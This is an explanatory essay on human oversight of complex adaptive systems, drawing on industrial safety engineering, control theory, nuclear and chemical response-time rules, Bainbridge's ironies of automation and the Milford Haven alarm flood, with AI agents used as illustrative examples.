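# Human oversight of complex adaptive systems: when a person should be in the loop and when intervention gives real control

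## What makes a system hard to predict, and what a human in the loop is

Human oversight is how people keep a system within acceptable limits. It includes setting those limits, watching the system, reviewing what it has done, and stepping in to correct it, whether before, during or after it acts. Operators of chemical plants, power grids and aircraft have done this work for generations. Companies now face the same task when they deploy AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. These agents often act faster than any person can follow.

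Human oversight is fairly simple when engineers can predict what a machine will do. It is much harder with a complex adaptive system, which has many parts that change their behaviour in response to one another and to outside intervention. Nobody can list in advance everything such a system might do, and intervening may change how it behaves next.

### Complex adaptive systems

The computer scientist John Holland gave the term "complex adaptive system" much of its present meaning. In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, Holland (2006) counted markets, ecosystems, the immune system and the Internet as examples. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) note in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that the broader term "complex system" has no standard definition. They place such systems somewhere between a predictable mechanical clock and an unpredictable roll of the dice. A system doesn't have to be large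 to qualify. In *Safer Complex Systems*, McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021) include even Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, because its patterns are hard to foresee from those rules.

Road traffic shows the properties that make a system hard to predict. It has feedback because when one driver brakes, the driver behind brakes too, and so does the next. It is nonlinear, meaning that effects are not proportional to causes, so a tap on the brakes that does nothing on an empty road can grow into a jam on a full one. The jam is emergent, meaning that it is a property of the traffic as a whole and not of any one car, so "phantom" jams can form and dissolve without an accident or roadworks. Drivers also adapt by changing their routes when the roads change.

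An improvement to a system can make things worse once the system adapts. In the standard example of Braess's paradox, 4,000 drivers choose between two routes. Each route has a fast road that takes 45 minutes however busy it is, and a narrow road that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The city then builds a shortcut that takes no time to drive and lets drivers take both narrow roads and skip both fast ones. Each driver saves time by using it whatever the others do, so all 4,000 use it, and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. If the city closed the shortcut, each trip would take 65 minutes again.

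A power grid is a technical example. When one line fails, its load immediately shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and fail too. Xu and colleagues describe how grid designers responded by shifting their focus from spare components towards network resilience, with backup supplies for the most connected substations and live monitoring of loads.

Two things limit prediction in such systems. Small errors can grow over time, so only short forecasts work. Interactions can also amplify or damp a disturbance, so researchers may know the statistical pattern of responses but not how large the response to a particular disturbance will be. Holland warned that studying the parts and adding up the results does not work. According to McDermid and colleagues, there is also no guarantee that a system will react the same way to the same intervention twice. Complex systems can still be influenced.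 Holland observed that all the well-studied ones have "lever points" where a simple action has a lasting, directed effect, as a vaccine does on the immune system, but he added that there is no theory of where to look for them.

### Are neural networks such systems?

In a 2023 essay, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems. A deep neural network consists of layers of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights together, each in the context of all the others, and nobody writes down the resulting behaviour in advance. Steinhardt pointed out that networks often learn several copies of the same function, that new kinds of behaviour appear as developers build larger networks, and that researchers noticed some unwanted behaviours, such as telling users what they want to hear, only once they ran large-scale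 automated tests.

If that is right, ordinary reliability engineering misses part of the problem. It relies mainly on making each part dependable, dividing the system into modules to contain faults, and duplicating critical parts. Dependable parts help little when the problem is how they interact. Modules that develop side by side adapt to each other and stop being separate. Duplication makes a self-organised system harder to steer because activity blocked on one path can move to another, as traffic does when a street is closed.

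Aerospace provides firmer evidence for the first of these points. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) cites the losses of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander, in which every component met its specification and the error was in the overall design. It also describes a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software for safety. All the software problems in its flight tests came from the system added to manage the two versions.

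Steinhardt granted that an artificial neuron, unlike a driver or a trader, is not an agent and has no goals. But he argued that groups of neurons might come to act like agents inside the network, and that the network is itself part of a larger system of users, companies and other software. The second argument is stronger. Once a developer freezes a network's weights, it no longer learns as it did in training, but its users keep looking for prompts that get round its safeguards, and text it produces can end up in the training data of its successors. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about the settings where companies now use AI, in which decisions rely on partial observation and delayed feedback, and other parties adapt.

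Testing can only partly make up for this. A large random sample of cases supports an estimate of how often a network will fail on similar cases, but not of how often it will fail in circumstances unlike the tests, where people most want someone watching. *AI and World Models* (2026) overstates the limits of testing when it argues that, because no theory connects a network's inputs to its outputs, passing a test case shows nothing about any other case.

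### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a related conclusion about industrial plants decades earlier, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. His theory uses two dimensions. *Interactive complexity* is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot immediately understand. *Tight coupling* means that processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a summary from the US agency for health-care quality, describes a tightly coupled process as one that has to finish within a certain period once it is under way.

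Complexity and coupling are independent. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes a dam as tightly coupled but simple. When part of it fails, everyone understands what is happening, even if nobody can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that small failures in such a plant will sooner or later combine into an accident that no one foresaw or has time to stop. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

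The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is the model case of a system that is hard to predict. Four things went wrong. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted. Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident saw what the others had missed.

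Perrow also saw a dilemma for whoever runs a system that is both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires fast central decisions, because only people at the top can see the whole system. But complexity means the people nearest the equipment need to decide, because only they can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both, and concluded that society should redesign, scale back or give up some systems.

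A group of researchers replied that some organisations seem to manage it. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on aircraft carriers, which they considered the most extreme and least stable of the activities they examined. Related work covered air traffic control and electricity grids. These organisations had few catastrophes relative to their chances to fail, which the researchers attributed to training, learning from near misses, spare capacity and safety goals shared at every level. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) summarises their answer to the dilemma as centralising the goals while giving operators wide freedom to act. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that every AI system is deployed by an organisation of people, and that in high-risk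 uses the people and the AI together have to work as a high-reliability organisation.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers are wrong. Air traffic control is safe, they argue, because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or divert the plane, and the high-reliability researchers reported that crews knew almost everything technical about their work. These cases support Perrow more than they refute him. But Perrow is pessimistic because he treats redundancy as the only remedy, when engineers can also simplify a design, decouple its parts or replace a dangerous material with a harmless one.

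If high-reliability organisations owed their record to thorough technical knowledge and plenty of slack, as critics of the high-reliability school argue, a company running neural networks cannot get the same results by copying their culture, because it lacks the knowledge. It can still build in slack, which is a design choice. Dulac and colleagues note in passing, more hopefully, that designers can fit lifeboats without foreseeing every way a ship might sink.

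### Control without full prediction

A thermostat works on the same principle. It holds a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather or who will open a window. It measures the temperature, compares it with the target and switches the heating on or off. Bechhoefer recounts in *Control Theory for Physicists* that Jean-Simon Bonnemain patented a temperature controller in 1783 and used it to run central heating. The controller was built around a metal rod that bent as it warmed. James Clerk Maxwell published the first theoretical analysis of such regulators 85 years later.

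Engineers call this arrangement a feedback loop. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a textbook on feedback systems, describes its parts as sensing, computation and actuation:

```
target --> compare and decide --> act --> room, plant or AI agent
                   ^                                |
                   |                                |
                   +----------- measure <-----------+
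```

Feedback is useful because models are always somewhat wrong. With a perfect model of the room and the weather, someone could programme the whole winter's heating in October and would not need a thermometer.

The loop needs a measurement that reflects the state of the system, a target to compare it with, an action that has a real effect, and enough time for that effect to occur before the harm does. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who write about safety management in nuclear power, give a slightly different list: observability, a preference function (a way of ranking outcomes), controllability, and a model of the system. Even a thermostat contains a tiny model in their sense, which is that heating makes a room warmer.

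In a complex adaptive system, a person may not know even roughly which way their own action will push the system. A planner who builds roads to shorten journeys assumes that more roads mean shorter journeys, but in the Braess network an added road makes journeys longer. If the planner measures the longer journeys and responds by building still more roads, feedback may make things worse. Control therefore requires knowing the rough direction of an action's effect, though it doesn't require predicting everything the system will do.

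A feedback loop can also fail because its corrections come too late. The governors that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the 1780s opened or closed the steam valve according to the engine's speed. They tended to make the engine "hunt", swinging above and below the right speed before it settled, and some engines never settled. The same kind of delay leads people to turn a shower tap too far when the hot water is slow to come.

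### In, on and out of the loop

A person can occupy different places in the diagram. A *human in the loop* stands between the system's decision and its action, so the system cannot take a given action until that person approves it. For example, an AI agent may have to wait for approval before it sends a payment.

With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as pilots do with automatic flight guidance. The person in effect runs a second, slower loop around the automatic one. This outer loop has the same requirements: something to observe, an idea of what is acceptable, a switch that works, and time to use it.

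When the person is *out of the loop*, nobody can step in while the system acts. This need not be negligence. In an example from Manheim and Homewood's *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), a car's fuel injection works too quickly for any human to supervise, so engineers set its limits beforehand. People may also examine the results later, which Manheim and Homewood call "after the loop".

These labels fit single actions better than whole systems. The same AI agent might read files with nobody watching, edit them while a programmer watches, and need permission to delete them. The label can also depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. Manheim and Homewood describe a factory line with a human quality inspector, which a manager could document as one system with a person in the loop or as an automated line with a separate check. Being in the loop does not guarantee influence. Manheim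 and Homewood write that a person adds only "a veneer of human oversight" if their whole job is to approve what a computer has already decided.

### Control and oversight

Oversight, in its usual broad sense, is all the work described at the start of this section. One part of it is control, the power to change what a system does while the change can still affect the outcome. People often use the two words interchangeably.

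Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight more sharply, and call the two together "supervision". In their scheme, control acts directly on the system before or during operation, through programmed limits, required approvals or shutdown procedures. Oversight either works through management and policy or comes after the event, through audits, accident reports, appeals and legal liability. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight more often finds them, repairs the damage or gives someone a reason to avoid future failures.

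Manheim and Homewood say that a person on the loop exercises oversight by watching a system and control by stepping in. They argue that oversight can prevent a failure only through control. An alarm that alerts an engineer prevents nothing if the engineer cannot stop the process, and a team that attacks a system before release to find its weaknesses makes nobody safer until someone fixes them. Oversight after the fact can be enough when people can undo the harm, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent transfer, but not when a machine has killed someone.

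Anyone who designs oversight for such a system has to work out when a person should make the decision and whether that person's intervention changes anything.

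## Whether a person can act in time

Before engineers in chemical plants and refineries rely on an operator to prevent an accident, they add up the time the operator needs to act and compare it with the time the process allows.

### The time budget

The *process safety time* is the time between the start of a dangerous deviation and the harm it would cause if nobody and nothing responded. An operator never gets all of it, because some passes before the deviation is large enough to set off an alarm, and near the end there is a point after which no action helps. The *maximum allowable response time* is the time from when the deviation crosses the warning limit to that point. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, derive it from the behaviour of the process alone, regardless of how fast the operator is hoped to respond.

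The first part of the budget is detection, which takes seconds when an alarm sounds in a staffed control room. If operators find a fault only by walking round the plant every four hours, Bridges and colleagues count at least four hours. If they find it through a laboratory sample, the count includes the time between samples, the trip to the laboratory, the wait, the analysis and the report back.

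Then the operator has to work out what is wrong and decide what to do. Analysts disagreed so much about how long this takes that Bridges and colleagues set fixed times. They allow five minutes for a clear alarm in a simple process and ten minutes in a complex one, if the operator has a troubleshooting guide at hand. The ten-minute figure comes from 1983 estimates for nuclear control rooms, which put the chance of a correct diagnosis at 90% after ten minutes and 99% after forty.

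Senior operators and an engineer then estimate how long the action itself takes. The equipment adds delays because instruments lag behind the process and a large valve may need minutes to close.

Suppose that a valve sticks open and a tank will overflow an hour later. The level crosses the alarm limit after 25 minutes. Liquid already in the pipe will keep draining into the tank, so a second valve has to be shut by minute 55. That leaves a maximum allowable response time of 30 minutes, which the operator might spend like this:

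| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The instrument registers the level and the alarm sounds | 2 |
| The operator notices the alarm | 1 |
| The operator diagnoses the fault and decides what to do | 10 |
| The operator walks to the second valve and starts its motor | 9 |
| The motor closes the valve | 3 |
| Total | 25 |

The operator can respond with five minutes to spare. Without the alarm, an operator who makes rounds every four hours might reach the tank three hours after it overflowed.

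Bridges and colleagues usually want the maximum allowable response time to be no more than half the process safety time, as it is here. They also want it to be longer than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and longer than 10 minutes if someone has to go out into the plant. Bridges (2017) had already given the same three thresholds in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*. If experts judge that the operator has less than 15 minutes to detect, diagnose and act, their judgement is not enough, and the plant has to support its claim with a human reliability calculation or timed drills. Several other conditions require the same closer check, including a response that needs more than one person.

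A response with six minutes available meets the five-minute minimum but can hardly pass under the standard allowance, which counts five or ten minutes for the decision alone. The plant would need drills to show that its operators are faster.

Operators often respond within the time allowed. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three companies, covering twelve alarms. Average response times for the alarms ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes, and nobody failed. But supervisors started each drill by handing the operator a card that described the alarm, so the drills didn't measure how long it takes to notice an alarm. The operators also knew the alarms and had practised the responses.

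According to Bridges and colleagues, a plant may not count a human response as protection if it depends on diagnosing a novel fault, however much time is available. This is a serious restriction for complex adaptive systems, where many of the faults that matter will be new. A person may still be able to stop such a system without understanding it, if stopping is safe.

### The thirty-minute rule in nuclear power

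Nuclear regulators require more time for operators to act than the chemical industry does. WENRA's *Safety Reference Level for Existing Reactors 2020* (2021), a common standard of western European regulators, requires reactors to cope without operator action for 30 minutes after the event that starts an accident, such as a burst pipe. The operating company must justify any exception and support it with written procedures that its staff regularly practise in a full simulator. WENRA expects at least one emergency shutdown system to stop the chain reaction within four to six seconds.

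*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the current guide from the British regulator ONR, also uses about 30 minutes, but counts from when the instruments show the operator that the plant needs protection. It cites guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gives 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site as examples of a suitable minimum.

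The 1984 US standard for nuclear plants set simple timing requirements for deciding whether a safety system could wait for an operator or had to start automatically, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), includes methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time each manual action needs.

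Under the British rule, if an alarm shows at noon that the plant needs protection, the company cannot assume any operator action before 12:30 in its safety analysis, even if the crew would probably be ready at 12:10. If the crew would need until 12:40 to understand the fault, the company can assume action only from 12:40. The crew must then finish the action while there is still time for the safety system to bring the plant to a safe condition. If the control room sends someone to a valve elsewhere on the site, the time for the walk and the work is added to the first 30 minutes.

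ONR describes the 30 minutes as a design principle, not a measurement of how long people need. It requires designers to install automatic systems with enough capacity, such as enough cooling water, to manage an accident without operators at first. The principle is based on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress, many alarms are sounding and they don't yet know the state of the plant. The Three Mile Island accident fits this premise, because operators made it worse by responding to misleading readings as they had been trained to.

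During the half hour, operators can still start a safety system early or repair one that has failed to start. But ONR expects the design to prevent them from switching off a system that is responding correctly to a real need.

ONR accepts shorter times for some simple tasks. A crane driver may get credit for reacting in less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already controlling the load and has almost nothing to diagnose, since only a few things can go wrong and the right response is always to stop the crane. Someone who supervises a fast system through a single well-marked stop button is in a similar position if stopping is always the right response. Choosing among several remedies takes far more time.

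### The mathematics of delay

Whether a person can act in time depends on how much the problem grows while people respond, so thirty minutes may be plenty for one system and too little for another. Control theory gives a limit for cases where a person tries to steer a system back to normal.

Let *x* be the size of a deviation, such as the number of degrees by which a tank is too hot. Left alone, it grows in proportion to its size, so that d*x*/d*t* = *ax*. The doubling time is then about 0.69/*a*. An operator applies a correction in proportion to the measured deviation, but the measurement is already τ minutes old when the correction takes effect:

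d*x*/d*t* = *a·x*(*t*) − *k·x*(*t* − τ)

The number *k* is the strength of the correction. Without a delay, any *k* larger than *a* brings the deviation to zero. With a delay, each correction responds to an earlier deviation, so the system can overshoot and swing back and forth, as Watt's steam engines did. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) prove in *Stabilization of Nonautonomous Linear Parabolic Equations with Inputs Subject to Time-Delay* that no choice of *k* can stabilise the system once *a*τ reaches 1.

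The reason takes only a few lines of trigonometry. On the border between settling down and running away, the deviation swings back and forth for ever at a constant size, like cos ω*t*. Putting this into the equation gives *a* = *k* cos ωτ and ω = *k* sin ωτ. Dividing the second by the first gives tan ωτ = ω/*a*, and therefore

*a*τ = ωτ / tan ωτ

At the shortest delay where this happens, ωτ is between 0 and 90 degrees. The tangent of such an angle is larger than the angle in radians, so the right-hand side is less than 1. The system therefore becomes unstable before *a*τ reaches 1, however strong the correction is. This means the total delay must be shorter than 1/*a*, which is about 1.44 doubling times.

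A stronger correction shortens the delay the system can tolerate. If *k* is only slightly larger than *a*, the limit is almost 1.44 doubling times, though the system recovers very slowly. If *k* is twice *a*, the limit falls to about 0.87 doubling times, and if *k* is five times *a*, to about 0.40. An operator who reacts forcefully to old readings can therefore destabilise a system that a gentler operator would have kept stable.

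Practical designs need to stay well below the theoretical limit. In his lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) keeps *a*τ below 0.33, which limits the delay to a little under half a doubling time. The loop itself will always amplify some disturbances by a factor of at least e^(*a*τ), which is about 1.4 at Åström's limit and 2.7 at the theoretical one.

Balancing a stick on a fingertip tests whether a person can act in time. A short stick falls faster than a long one, leaving less time to react. Åström calculates that a person, with a nerve delay of 0.07 seconds, can reliably balance a stick longer than about half a metre, while a camera-based controller with a delay of 0.02 seconds could balance one of four centimetres. Stein (2003) assumes that people can control movements up to about two cycles per second and finds that balancing becomes much harder below a foot and a half,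 which is close to Åström's half metre.

The table applies the limits to a slow and a fast system. Its last column covers a different problem, in which a person only wants to stop the system and has to finish before the deviation becomes harmful. The column assumes that an alarm sounds when the deviation is a thousandth of the harmful size, which leaves about ten doublings before it becomes harmful.

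| Doubling time | Steering is impossible from a delay of | Delay within Åström's limit | Time left to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 14.4 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 14.4 seconds | 4.8 seconds | 100 seconds |

With a doubling time of ten minutes, an operator who takes twelve minutes in total to respond can in theory steer the system. But the correction would have to be between one and about 1.3 times the growth rate, and hardly anyone knows a complex system that precisely. A delay of 4.8 minutes allows much more error, since any correction between one and about four times the growth rate would work. An operator with the twelve-minute delay could stop the system with more than an hour to spare.

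With a doubling time of ten seconds, the system changes too fast for anyone to steer it by deliberating. Even the 100 seconds available to stop it is less than the chemical industry's five-minute minimum. Making the alarm ten times more sensitive, if that were possible without constant false alarms, would trigger it only about 33 seconds earlier.

The most important thing the simple model leaves out is prediction. A controller with a model of the system and a record of its own recent corrections can estimate the present state from an old measurement and act on the estimate. Kunisch and Rodrigues devote most of their paper to controllers of this kind, which can work at delays where simple proportional correction fails. An experienced operator does something similar by correcting for where the process is heading. But prediction requires a good model, so it will help least with systems that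 people understand poorly. Any error in the starting estimate also grows during the delay, along with the deviation.

The model also assumes that the operator can apply a correction of any size, but real valves, brakes and budgets have a maximum. Stein stresses that unstable systems under control are only "locally stable", meaning that a large enough disturbance will carry them beyond recovery. If the deviation doubles every ten seconds and a correction takes a minute to arrive, the deviation grows 64-fold in the meantime. The operator therefore has to catch it while it is less than 1/64 of the largest deviation the equipment can reverse.

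Many kinds of harm don't grow this way. An AI agent that deletes a database does the damage in one step, so there is no small early deviation to measure. The growth equation doesn't apply in that case, and a person can help only by acting before the deletion.

### Bainbridge's rule

Whether a person or an automatic device should act depends on speed. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) said that a process should shut down automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap, a rule that is still useful. The difficult cases are processes that are expensive to stop, or that people can't simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight.

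Bainbridge considered manual shutdown usable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If a failure takes only a few seconds and gives no warning, she argued, the process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She thought the process should not be built if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

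Bainbridge thought operators who have between seconds and minutes to act might "buy time" with responses they had practised until they no longer needed to think. Operators need frequent training on a realistic simulator to do this, and someone has to understand the possible failures well enough to be sure the training covers every category of failure. If the response involves more separate actions than a person can perform in the time, the designer has to automate some of them.

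The rule fits the calculations above fairly well. No one can respond deliberately to a process that leaves only seconds, while one that leaves half an hour may suit a trained operator. But "several minutes" is too vague to settle the cases in between. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who is doing other work when the alarm sounds has not had that time and will have to act on very little information. That person may be able to shut a plant down in several minutes but need much longer to find out what is wrong with it.

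Bainbridge ruled out relying on a human operator for very fast failures, because a person who cannot respond in time adds no protection. Engineers, however, often treat the operator as the fallback for whatever they couldn't automate.

### When the system speeds up

Bainbridge's rule assumes that designers know, before they build a process, how fast it can fail. That assumption is reasonable for a boiler, whose physics stay the same, but weaker for software that a company keeps updating or a system whose parts learn and adapt.

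Suppose a company uses AI agents to issue refunds, and a faulty instruction makes them issue 20 wrongful refunds a minute. The company can tolerate 2,000, which gives a process safety time of 100 minutes. An alarm sounds after the first 200, ten minutes in. Following the chemical industry's practice, the company allows half the process safety time, or 50 minutes, for the response. Its staff have shown in drills that they can notice the alarm, find the cause and stop the agents in 25 minutes.

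The company then installs a new model that works four times as fast. The same fault now produces 80 wrongful refunds a minute, which reach the limit after 25 minutes. The alarm sounds after two and a half minutes. The staff respond as quickly as before, but they now stop the agents two and a half minutes too late. Nobody has changed the alarm, the staff or the procedure, and the old drill results still show a comfortable pass.

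The company would not have noticed the change by applying Bainbridge's wording, since 25 minutes is still several minutes. Recalculating the time budget would have shown that the staff needed all the available time once the agents worked twice as fast. The company could have calculated that speed on the first day and made staying below it a condition of relying on people. A simpler solution follows from the first part of Bainbridge's rule, since pausing refunds does little harm. The system could pause them automatically after a fixed number of suspicious refunds, which would work at either speed.

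Nuclear regulators already require something like this recalculation. WENRA expects plants to review their design assumptions regularly, and whenever operating experience or important new safety information gives a reason to. ONR recommends checking whether a foreseeable delay in the operators' response would have a "cliff edge" effect, in which a small change in timing leads to a much worse outcome. The same check would work for a foreseeable increase in the system's speed. A review on a fixed schedule is too slow for software that may change every week, so the company has to measure the speed again after each change that could affect it.

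The recalculation may show that people have become too slow and that no automatic response is reliable enough. Bainbridge argued that such a process should not be built. For a system already in use, the equivalent is to slow it down, go back to the earlier version or switch it off, and each of these becomes harder once customers depend on the faster version.

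## Watching for faults and taking over

A time budget counts the minutes an operator needs to respond, provided the operator is paying attention, knows what the process is doing and can still run it by hand. Automation tends to weaken all three, which is the main subject of Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*.

Designers often automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but designers make mistakes too. They still need an operator to watch the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, call someone more experienced or take over. Bainbridge ranked this among the worst kinds of job because it is very boring but very responsible, and gives the operator no opportunity to build or keep the skills it requires. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

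### Why watching fails

An operator may spend the night in front of a screen while a computer keeps a chemical reactor at 80 degrees, and on most nights nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. The half-hour isn't a sharp cutoff, but a night shift lasts many times longer. Requiring the operator to log the temperature doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

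The display may also look normal while a fault develops. Suppose the cooling pipes slowly clog. The computer responds as its designers intended, by opening the cooling valve further:

| Time | Cooling valve | Reactor temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | 40% open | 80 °C |
| 00:00 | 60% open | 80 °C |
| 02:00 | 80% open | 80 °C |
| 04:00 | 100% open | 80 °C |
| 04:30 | 100% open | 86 °C |

An alarm set at 85 degrees sounds at about 04:25, more than six hours after the fault began. By then the operator has no cooling left to add. Bainbridge described this as automatic control "camouflaging" a failure, and argued that the automatic system should also monitor the variables it controls for unusual movements. An alarm on the valve, set at 70% open, would have sounded at about 01:00.

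The operator also has to judge whether the computer's decisions are right. If engineers can specify those decisions completely, a computer can make them faster than a person, using more variables and applying the criteria more exactly. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But the company may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for these decisions. In that case, Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible.

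That is too strong as a general rule, because recognising a bad result is often easier than producing a good one. Someone who can't calculate the best valve setting can still see that a tank is overflowing. The argument applies best where a bad decision looks good until much later. For example, a manager who can't program can see whether an AI agent's software runs, but not whether it contains a security flaw.

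### Why taking over is hard

At 04:25 the operator in the example has to take control of the reactor. In studies Bainbridge cited, experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with as few adjustments as possible, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. Without practice, people lose the fine judgement of how strongly to correct and when. The strength *k* and the delay τ of a correction determine whether it settles a system or destabilises it.

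An operator who was skilled five years ago may therefore be a beginner again. Beginners have to wait and see what each adjustment does. If the temperature then swings, they can't easily tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or they have overcorrected. The operator also needs more skill than usual, because something has probably already gone wrong with the process.

Diagnosis suffers in a similar way. People retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. Companies whose programmers now mostly review code written by AI agents could face the same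 problem when the people who learned to write code themselves retire.

The operator also lacks a picture of the plant's present state. People who control a process by hand remember recent readings and what they concluded from them, such as what the process will probably do next and what they plan to do about it. That is why Bainbridge's manual operators came in before their shifts began. The night operator has been in the room for hours but has made no decisions about the reactor, and so has drawn few such conclusions.

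Modern aircraft make a takeover harder still because the crew supervises several automatic systems that affect one another. In 2025, Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, and Woods (2025) lists their findings in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. They found that automation can counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to fix a worsening situation. One automatic system can hide the misbehaviour of another and, by compensating for it, put the aircraft into an unusual state that is even harder for the crew to recover from. Crews sometimes could not tell which system had authority over which function. Control then passed to them late, in what the researchers called "bumpy, large" transfers.

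Because the eighteen events were selected, they can show that these things happen but not how often. They also show that Bainbridge's camouflage problem, which she described for single control loops, can get worse when loops compensate for one another. The researchers found that the crew played a central part in resolving the trouble, usually by reconfiguring the automation rather than simply switching it off.

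### Alarms and alarm floods

Bainbridge concluded that an automatic system with audible alarms has to watch for rare events, because people cannot. But somebody still has to notice if the alarm system itself stops working, and an operator who has relied on it for months is unlikely to. Bainbridge suggested "alarms on alarms" where necessary, but warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse people.

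HSE, the British regulator for workplace safety, wants every alarm to be useful to the operator, to have a defined response and to sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. By this standard, a signal that only reports a change should not be an alarm. For a fault nobody foresaw, the defined response can only be general, such as pausing the system and calling an expert.

A single large disturbance can push hundreds of measurements past their limits within minutes, and each may have its own alarm. Even if all the alarms are correct, there are so many that the few that matter are hard to notice. Engineers call this an alarm flood.

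The best-known example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on Sunday 24 July 1994. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the incident began that morning with a severe electrical storm. Lightning started a fire in the unit that first separates the crude oil, and staff shut that unit down. The storm also disturbed several other units. During the morning, staff shut down every unit of the neighbouring cracking plant except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

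In the cracker, a vessel's outlet valve had closed, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where refineries burn off excess gas. A drum on the way to the flare separates liquid from the gas, but the flare system was not designed for so much liquid. Liquid broke through the drum, and the drum's outlet pipe failed.

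About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped. The cloud reached an ignition source about 110 metres away and exploded, about five hours after the storm first disturbed the plant. Because the explosion had disabled the flare system, the safest course was to let the fires burn while crews cooled nearby vessels. The last fire went out on Tuesday evening.

The operators had faced a barrage of alarms throughout those five hours. HSE's full investigation counted 275 in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. The chemical industry's standard is to allow an operator five minutes to diagnose a single clear alarm in a simple process. Another 125 alarms would have arrived in that time at the rate HSE counted.

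Current industry guidance sets far lower limits. Publication 191 of the engineering users' association EEMUA, to which HSE refers plant managers, treats an average of one alarm every ten minutes per operator as acceptable in steady running. It considers up to ten alarms manageable in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The American standard ISA-18.2 likewise classes more than ten alarms per operator in ten minutes as a flood. The operators at Milford Haven received about 25 times as many. Plant managers have to check both figures, because bursts don't show up in an average. A plant with 144 alarms a day meets the steady-state limit even if 100 of them arrive in the same quarter of an hour.

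Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the accident. HSE also blamed poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and control-room graphics that gave no overview of the process. An overview that compared the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it could have revealed that the valve reading was false. HSE also found that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Shutting it down didn't require them to understand the fault, and they had ten times the half hour that nuclear regulators allow for, but the operators spent that time dealing with alarms.

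### Evidence of lost skills

Bainbridge argued mostly from experience in process plants and older laboratory work. The use of AI in colonoscopy provides a more recent test. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer, while detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors who come to rely on the marks may find fewer polyps when the software is off.

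The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss, by Budzyń and colleagues. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured factors. But they did not assign the software at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the difference.

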